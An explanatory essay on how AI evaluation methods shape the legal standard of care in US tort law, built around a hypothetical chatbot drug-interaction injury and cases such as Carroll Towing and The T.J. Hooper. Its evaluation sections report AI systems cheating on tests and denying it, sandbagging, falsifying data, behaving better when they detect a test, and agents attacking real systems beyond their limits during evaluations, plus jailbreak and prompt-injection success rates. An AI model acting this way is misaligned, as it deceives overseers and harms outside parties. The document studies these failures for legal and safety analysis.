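# How AI evaluation science shapes the legal standard of care

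## How does a court decide whether an AI developer was careful enough?

The standard of care is the level of caution that the law requires of a defendant in the circumstances. In the United States it belongs to tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury for money. Each state has its own tort law, which applies to a new technology by default, even before a legislature passes a statute about it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that an AI developer therefore already owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage.

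It is much less clear what that duty requires in practice. A car maker accused of carelessness can cite decades of crash tests. An AI developer has evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. Most of these are only a few years old, and researchers still disagree about how much they reveal. When someone blames a chatbot for an injury, the lawsuit may depend on which tests the developer ran and which ones a careful developer would have run.

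### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

In a hypothetical case, a 60-year-old man tells a general-purpose chatbot early in a long conversation that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Forty messages later, he asks what to take for a sore knee. The chatbot recommends a normal dose of ibuprofen without warning him that it raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. He takes it for a week and then spends nine days in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The developer had tested the model on thousands of medical questions, including some about drug interactions, but had always asked each question on its own. Nobody had checked whether the model still took account of a drug mentioned much earlier in a conversation.

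Damage, such as hospital bills, lost wages and pain, is easy to show here. A negligence claim still requires it, so a developer that tests almost nothing is not liable for negligence if nobody is hurt.

Developers often contest duty first. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI companies' own public acknowledgements of misuse make it harder to call misuse a surprise. They also call foreseeability a pliable concept, and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that anyone could have foreseen. The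 warfarin case is simpler because no criminal comes between the chatbot and the injury, and people obviously ask chatbots about their health.

Evaluations are relevant to breach, which means conduct that falls below the standard of care. A plaintiff can't prove breach just by showing that the model gave a bad answer. He has to name something the developer should have done but didn't, such as testing long conversations, adding a drug-interaction check, or delaying the release. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main legal basis for AI liability but would ease this burden in some cases. If a model behaves much as a criminal would, or plainly falls short of the safe performance that people are entitled to expect, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of breach. Products liability already has a similar rule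 for malfunctions.

Finally, the plaintiff must prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach (but-for causation). When the breach is a missing test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the flaw, that the developer would have fixed it, that the fix would have changed this particular answer, and that the man would have heeded the caution. If each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which is too low to count as "probably". Juries do not usually multiply like this, but a good defense lawyer will attack every step.

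### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable care" more precise is the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug that was moving other barges adjusted its lines badly. The *Anna C* broke loose along with five other barges and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs on the scene had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later.

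Had the barge's owner been careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand went through a century of similar cases and found no general rule. He proposed that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L

In words, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

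Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbor raises the danger, and that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in a harbor that busy, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He left the question of nights open and thought custom might settle it. (Courts treat custom as evidence but not as conclusive, a position they usually trace to an earlier tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*.) Because the owner had been careless, it could recover only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

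Suppose that in the warfarin case, testing long conversations and fixing any flaws found would cost $100,000, and that without this work there is a 10% chance that the flaw will cause $3 million in injuries. P × L is then $300,000, three times the cost, so skipping the test is negligent if the test always finds the flaw. But if the test's sensitivity, the share of real flaws it detects, is only 25%, the test prevents $75,000 of expected harm, which is less than it costs, and skipping it is not negligent under the formula. The result therefore depends on the test's sensitivity, which the developer may never have measured.

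Judges generally tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and few jurors ever see the Hand formula. The formula is more useful to the lawyers, who have to argue about whether a given precaution was worth its cost.

### When a chatbot counts as a product

The injured man could also sue in products liability, which covers harm caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Most states allow such claims under strict liability, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes, so in principle he would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

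A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a crack in a bottle. This category fits software poorly because every copy is the same. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate caution, such as no notice that a chatbot may lose track of medical details in a long conversation. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so it is present even when the product is exactly what its maker intended.

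Design claims look the most like negligence. In many states the plaintiff has to show that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, and the court weighs the danger of the design against its benefits. This resembles Hand's comparison, but applied to the product rather than to the people who made it. Other courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which leaves the maker less room to argue that it did its best. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe products liability as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies by state. Plaintiffs' lawyers hedge by pleading both. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

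All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. On that question, lawyers most often cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months talking with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people and, in some cases, therapists. Google had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech and that Character.AI is a service, not a product.

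Florida law gave the judge in *Garcia* little guidance on whether an app is a product. The legal text that Florida courts follow gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but doesn't define the term. Courts had generally refused to treat words and ideas as products in suits over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*, and they had split on social media platforms. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by a person who said the app had distracted the driver who hit them. The judge in *Garcia* similarly held that Character.AI is a product insofar as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The complaint had alleged several such defects, including the failure to confirm users' ages and the programming of characters to mimic human mannerisms. On the free speech question,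 the judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the app's output was speech.

The part of the order on duty bears more directly on testing, because the judge cited an alleged warning of the kind that internal testing regularly produces. The judge found it sufficient for a duty that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control, but found no authority for the theory that the company's control over its app amounted to control over the boy. Among the allegations the judge cited to show that the defendants knew of the dangers was that Google employees had warned, before Character.AI existed, that users might read too much meaning into a language model's text.

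The line between an app and its contents is unstable. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* objects that almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision. A plaintiff could therefore relabel nearly any complaint about words as a complaint about design. The warfarin case could be classed either way. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* (Tone, 2026) describes two foragers who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher over a defective product and a failure to check the facts, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them. A developer would argue that its chatbot's advice about ibuprofen is likewise a false statement in a published work. The injured man would have a stronger argument if he complained that the system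 dropped a safety-critical fact from earlier in the conversation, because that sounds like a fault in a machine.

### Who decides, and how far the cases have got

In an American injury trial, the judge decides questions of law, such as whether the defendant owed a duty, whether the complaint describes a valid claim, and which experts may testify. The jury decides questions of fact, which in most cases include whether the defendant was careful enough. Jurors know roughly how a careful driver behaves but not how a careful AI developer does, so both sides will hire expert witnesses to explain which tests existed at the time, what they cost, and what they would have found.

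Hardly any of this has happened yet. The *Garcia* ruling decided a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could plausibly establish liability. All but one of the claims survived, but none went before a jury. The parties reported a settlement in January 2026, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) also lists Character.AI as having settled. When the ruling came out, Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that intermediate wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. Because the case settled, it will not show whether that warning was right.

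Other suits have followed it. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them and stayed them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Those plaintiffs allege, among other things, that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, the National Law Review reports. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted thirteen new complaints in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states accuse the company of insufficient testing between model releases. Iowa added a separate count over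 how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, so an evaluation can itself be the conduct on trial.

No jury or appeals court appears to have decided a case about an injury from a chatbot yet. In the closest case, which concerned social media, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars. The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside on June 9, 2026. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* cautions that courts may reach different conclusions about language models, and that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule.

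The delay is partly because the cases are recent: the *Raine* complaint was filed only in August 2025, and most of the others came later. Delay is also normal in tort law, where a case can take years to reach a final judgment and the vast majority of viable claims settle first, because a trial is slow and expensive for both sides. An AI developer may also want to settle because a trial can make its internal test results public. Each settlement removes a chance for a court to rule on how much testing was enough.

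### The tests a court will hear about

If the warfarin case did reach a jury, the experts would discuss several kinds of evaluation. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as answer pharmacology questions or write working malware. In red-teaming, testers look for a model's flaws by trying to make it behave harmfully. For example, they might mention a dangerous drug and then send forty messages of small talk before asking for advice. A safeguard test checks whether a model refuses what it should refuse and whether the filters on its answers hold up against a determined user. Interpretability methods examine a model's internal workings and not only its outputs, so a researcher might use them to look for any trace of the warfarin when the model produced its advice. Developers publish a report with the model, called a system card, that describes their tests and results, and a plaintiff's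 lawyer will read it mainly to find what it omits.

The jury has to judge the developer against a reasonable developer, but nobody can yet say with much confidence what a reasonable developer would test. Engineers agree in advance on the speed, barrier and dummy for a crash test. Tests of long conversations about someone's health have no agreed length, list of drugs or rate of bad answers at which a developer ought to hold back the release. Opposing experts may both be truthful when one testifies that testing long conversations was an obvious step and the other testifies that, in the month of release, it was a research idea with an unknown error rate.

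## What can AI evaluations show today, and what can they not?

Suppose the developer's expert in the warfarin case testifies that the model answered 97% of drug-interaction questions correctly. The injured man's lawyer should ask whether the test is valid, meaning that it measures what the developer says it measures, since single questions may reveal little about a forty-message conversation. The lawyer should also ask how often the test detects real flaws (its sensitivity), how often it reports flaws that aren't there (its false-alarm rate), and whether anyone else who ran it got the same result. Few AI evaluations come with good answers to all four questions.

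### What a benchmark score means

The 97% would come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which means that a high score reflects the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. It warns that weak links between the tasks and that ability lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected policy. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical methods to compare models, so many of the published differences could be noise.

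Health benchmarks show how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, and on HealthBench Professional, a version built around clinicians' work. Both can reward long answers, because a longer answer is more likely to include something on the grader's list, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On HealthBench Professional, the deduction lowered the score of an older model, GPT-5.5, by 5.4 points, more than Astra's 4.2-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also believes that the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise.

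An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, separates three measures: average accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right at least once in several attempts, and the share that it gets right every time. If a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, and its errors are independent, it will answer correctly ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. A developer with millions of users will see inconsistent answers even if its benchmark doesn't measure consistency.

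Some tests come closer to the one the warfarin developer never ran. For mental health and self-harm, OpenAI now simulates long conversations in which an artificial user reacts to the model's replies, and checks every reply rather than only the last. It reports the share of replies that comply with its rules, which can be misleadingly reassuring. If 99% of replies comply and the failures are independent, about a third of forty-reply conversations contain at least one failure.

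### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 leading systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers choose a threat, such as a break-in to a computer network, and write tasks that represent steps in it. A cybersecurity task usually hides a "flag", a short string of characters that the model can reach only by defeating a simulated system's defenses, so a program can score each attempt. Scoring biology tasks takes more judgment. AISI has models write laboratory protocols, uses other models to grade them for feasibility, and has checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. It also gives its question sets to people with PhDs as an expert baseline, and they scored 38% in biology and 48%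 in chemistry.

The testers then remove whatever might hide the model's ability. In one exercise covering seven models and 122 runs, AISI allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Testing under such conditions can hurt people. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained and unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation.

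Each model usually attempts each task ten times, up to a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The size of that budget can greatly affect the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A larger budget made little difference on HealthBench, so the choice of budget matters most where a model can check its own work and try again.

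Larger budgets are not necessarily expensive. A secondhand summary of related research, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, puts the average 50-million-token run at about $10 and the most expensive at $60. A developer would struggle to argue in court that it couldn't afford this.

Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking a shortcut that the task forbids or puts out of scope, such as looking up the solution online or attacking the software that runs the test. Every model that AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating.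 AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that flagged the cheating can miss cases. Its staff also read transcripts to keep successful cheating out of published scores.

Reading transcripts also reveals more mundane faults. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and broken tools that a success rate alone would have hidden. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI uses readings from inside the model to identify refusals and counts them as successes, which gives a cautious upper bound on ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card, suggests that this adjustment explains the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores.

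If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, since the budget may have been too small or the tools badly set up. A high score can also be inconclusive if the test is too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a manipulation score in the range the company associates with a higher risk level, but calls the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and it used simulated targets instead of people.

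### Red-teaming

Red-teaming would matter more than capability tests in the warfarin case. Capability tests would add little, because nobody doubts that the model could discuss drug interactions. In red-teaming, the developer and the testers first agree on what counts as a failure, how long the search will last, and whether the testers may turn off filters or read the model's reasoning. The testers then try an attack, read the response and adjust, often using another AI to repeat this thousands of times. Someone has to check that each apparent failure is real. The developer tries to fix the confirmed failures and reruns the successful attacks on the new version.

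AISI reports how long an expert needs to defeat a model's safeguards, much as testing laboratories rate safes. For every system it had tested, AISI had found a method that worked across a range of harmful requests. This took ten minutes for one system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours and a new technique for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against unusually well. AISI also warns that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate.

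A comparison between an old model and a new one can also exaggerate the new one's advantage. For one of its tests, OpenAI built a fixed set of hostile prompts by having automated attackers target its earlier models. Those models did badly because the prompts were selected to defeat them. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose attacks it had kept out of training. This is a sensible control, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

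An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27% for its predecessor.

A recorded attack is good evidence that a flaw exists, and an opposing expert can repeat it if the same version of the model is still available. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter the flaw. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, so a 20% failure rate on such a test wouldn't mean that one conversation in five goes wrong, though plaintiffs will be tempted to read it that way.

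### What a clean result can prove

Evaluators need only one confirmed bad answer to prove that a model can give it, but if they see only good answers, they can only put an upper limit on how common the bad one is. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

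Statisticians use a rule of thumb that after n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the warfarin developer had run 1,000 long conversations about blood thinners without a mistake, the model could still get up to about 0.3% of such conversations wrong. If 100,000 people had such conversations each month, that could mean up to about 300 dangerous answers a month.

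The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test in which a model faces very hard hacking problems and can steal the answer from a system it isn't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks.

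AISI's results support this caution. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A defense expert could cite OpenAI's result of zero and a plaintiff's expert could cite AISI's 12%, and both would accurately describe how the same model respected limits during hacking tasks.

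### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen engineers deliberately equipped diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Language models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and may behave differently when they do. This ability is called evaluation awareness. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

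Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. A year later, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw in Astra weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest.

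A model's written reasoning reveals only some of its awareness of being tested, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how much an internal sense of being tested influenced the model's behavior. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

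Such percentages depend heavily on what the researchers count. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts. It also breaks the audit down by turn, with clear signs of awareness in only 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%.

A court would care more about whether the awareness changed the results. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect for Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that the effect can be large. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task where it could cheat, and in some runs added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable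 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a developer whose test is easy to recognize could underestimate cheating about fivefold.

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its environment is simulated may be careless in ways it wouldn't be with real systems. AISI raises this possibility about its own result with Astra, which often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. AISI is running follow-up experiments. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI's planted-answer test is contrived and easy to recognize, and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs. OpenAI replies in part that this reasoning seems to be largely about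 whether the task is deliberately impossible. Neither side has shown what Astra would have done if it had thought the task was real work.

One response is to build tests from real work. In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce a new ending with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the endings as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When another model had to pick the real ending from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks. This is far below Apollo's figures, though the tasks were very different. The method also needs a large store of past conversations, and OpenAI notes that its employees'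 coding is a poor guide to public use.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could in principle get around the problem of a model that behaves well only when watched. While a model produces text, it computes many internal values, called activations. Suppose a model recommends ibuprofen to a user who mentioned taking a blood thinner earlier in the conversation. To investigate whether the model still had that information, a researcher could record activations from conversations that mention a blood thinner and similar ones that don't, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. After checking the probe on new conversations, the researcher would apply it to the activations at the point where the model recommended ibuprofen. A strong signal would suggest that the model still had the information and didn't use it. If there was no signal, the information might be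 gone, or the probe might have missed it. The researcher could also suppress or strengthen the signal and see whether the advice changed, which would be better evidence of cause than the probe's correlation alone.

To learn how often such methods work, researchers need a model with a flaw they already know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting errors in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, using a mixture of interpretability, tests of behavior and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which failed, could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

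This is encouraging for audits with deep access, but it is hard to say how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams also had the training data. Three successes out of four is also a very small sample. Every team examined a model that had a hidden aim, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would mistakenly report one in a model that had none.

A harder exercise, an auditing game that AISI published in December 2025, gave worse results. It tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary ones. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising than those that used only their outputs, but produced false alarms.

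AISI had seen a similar pattern in its own research. Probes worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with outside tools. Monitors that read only the model's outputs and reasoning also became less accurate. AISI suggests that these monitors sometimes mistake honest errors for sandbagging.

When a flaw is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 109 alarms, of which only 9 will be real. A plaintiff who obtained the list of alarms in discovery would have an exhibit that looked persuasive, even though more than 90% of the alarms were false.

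Some interpretability tools have worked less well than hoped. Sparse autoencoders are meant to break a model's activations into pieces that a person can understand. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that detectors built on sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. The team cut back its work on the technique. This result is a reason to ask an expert witness which tool produced a finding. It doesn't count against interpretability in general, because the simple probes also used the model's internals.

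Companies still use these methods in their newest system cards. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware, while taking certain reckless or destructive actions, that they were transgressive. The evidence is a pattern of activations that the researchers associate with transgression, though a jury might well interpret it as a guilty mind. Negligence depends on what the developer knew or should have known, so the finding would matter to a court mainly because Anthropic made it and could have acted on it.

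### Whether someone else would get the same result

Outside experts often can't repeat a developer's test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the Astra system card gives barely any details of an internal test for made-up facts, not even the number of questions. Developers also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI misconfigured Astra's HealthBench test and corrected the scores nearly three weeks after publishing them.

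The model can also change after the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. They propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. Because that level is not yet feasible, an outside audit still depends partly on what the developer chooses to reveal. In the warfarin case, the experts would first have to establish whether anyone had tested the version that gave the advice.

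On the evidence so far, the main methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Validity | Known error rate | Reproducibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fair for the kind of question asked; weak for long conversations | Chance variation is easy to calculate; the share of flaws missed is usually unknown | Good if the questions, settings and model version are public | Low |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Good for showing that a model can do a task; weak for showing that it can't | No overall rate; a small budget cut one estimate of ability to a seventh | Fair, if testers use the same budget and tools | About $10 a run in one estimate for cyber tasks, plus expert time |
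| Red-teaming | Strong for showing that a flaw exists; weak for showing how common it is | Share of flaws missed unknown; a human check reduces false alarms | Good for a recorded attack on the same version; poor for the search that found it | Minutes to days of expert time |
| Deployment simulation | Fair for use that resembles the sampled conversations | Depends on the monitor, which can miss failures or raise false alarms | Poor for outsiders, who lack the private conversations | High; needs past conversations and heavy computing |
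| Interpretability audit | Promising for a narrow signal chosen in advance; unproven for a general search | Measured mainly on planted flaws; accuracy fell on a larger model and a harder task | Poor without access to the model's internals | High; needs specialists and deep access |

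## Does doing what other labs do count as reasonable care?

Industry custom is what firms in a trade ordinarily do. Parties offer it in court as evidence of what is reasonable. The developer in the warfarin case would probably argue that no other lab tested forty-message conversations about medicines either. OpenAI has made a similar argument in reply to California, saying every major lab faces the problem. The usual answer to these arguments comes from *The T.J. Hooper*, which Hand decided fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*.

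### The T.J. Hooper

On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, in fair weather for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. The government broadcast a forecast from Arlington twice a day, and on March 8 it predicted increasing easterly winds. Four other tugs on the same route took shelter that day behind the Delaware Breakwater. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* passed the breakwater around midnight and ran into a gale off New Jersey the next morning. On March 10 the last barge in each tow sank, after its crew had got off.

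Neither tug had received the forecasts. The owner had supplied no radios, and though each captain had his own, the *Hooper*'s was generally out of order and the *Montrose*'s was a home-made set that barely worked. Causation was unusually easy to prove, because one captain admitted he would "quite likely" have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts, and the other said he certainly would have.

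The owners of the lost coal sued the owner of the barges, who blamed the tugs. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* (1931), the trial judge, Coxe, held both the barges and the tugs at fault. The barges were unfit for the sea because one carried too much coal and the other leaked at least a foot of water a day. Coxe judged the tugs by custom. A captain had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios. Although many of these sets belonged to the captains, Coxe found that their use was almost universal and concluded that the tug owner had a duty to supply sets that worked.

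The tug owner appealed and lost again, for nearly the opposite reason. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, because only one company did so. The judges differed because Coxe counted tugs that had a radio on board, while Hand counted owners who provided one.

Hand then asked whether the lack of a custom excused the owner. He noted that an adequate radio set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and warned of dangers that a tug's crew could learn about in no other way. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But he said that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". Some precautions are so important that a defendant has no excuse for omitting them, even if everyone else omits them too.

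Lawyers usually quote that passage, although Hand didn't need it to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and some didn't, so the trade had no settled practice for him to overrule. He gave a narrower rule for that situation, which is that when some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. The narrower rule will often be more useful to someone suing an AI developer, because the labs' practices are divided too.

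Judges had rejected custom as a defense before *Hooper*. In *Mason v. The Steam-Tug William Murtaugh* (1880), a tug had towed a coal boat across New York Bay in a strong wind with the boat's hatches uncovered. The Southern District of New York held the tug liable, even though boats customarily travelled that way to save money on levelling the coal. Courts were still citing the Second Circuit's rule from *Hooper* in the 2000s, including in suits against a tobacco company and a hotel.

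### Epstein's criticism and the replies

Richard Epstein, a law professor, attacked the decision in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992). He argued that custom should normally settle the question when the injured party had a contract with the defendant. Tug owners, barge owners and coal shippers dealt with one another regularly. If radios prevented losses worth more than their cost, a tug company that supplied them could charge more or win business from its rivals. The surviving practice would therefore tend to be the one customers were willing to pay for, and a judge who knew nothing about towing would be unlikely to improve on it. Epstein also thought Hand had misread the record, and that Coxe's finding on custom alone would have decided the case. He gave custom much less weight when the victim was a stranger, since a stranger has no say in the bargain.

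This argument holds only if customers understand the risk and can take their business elsewhere. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, similarly distinguished customers from strangers in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993), a case about another drifting barge. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that protecting firms that follow custom also discourages better precautions. A firm that tries something new takes a legal risk that competitors avoid by following custom.

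Epstein's case for custom is strong for a hospital chain that licenses a model, because the chain can ask for the results of long-conversation tests and negotiate for better ones. The case is weak for the man with the sore knee. He also has a contract, because he accepted the terms of service, but he can't compare how well two chatbots remember a drug he mentioned forty messages ago. There is almost no case for custom when criminals use a model to break into a company's computers, because the company may have no contract with the developer.

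### Falling below custom and meeting it

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats both following a custom and departing from it as evidence, but neither as conclusive. In practice, departing from a custom usually hurts a defendant more than following one helps.

In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant suffered severe cuts when the glass door around his bathtub broke. The door was made of ordinary glass, and he offered evidence that landlords had for years been installing safety glass instead. New York's highest court held that this evidence could support a verdict against his landlord, but it ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard about a statute that didn't apply. Once other landlords are using safety glass, a defendant can hardly argue that it is unknown, impractical or too expensive.

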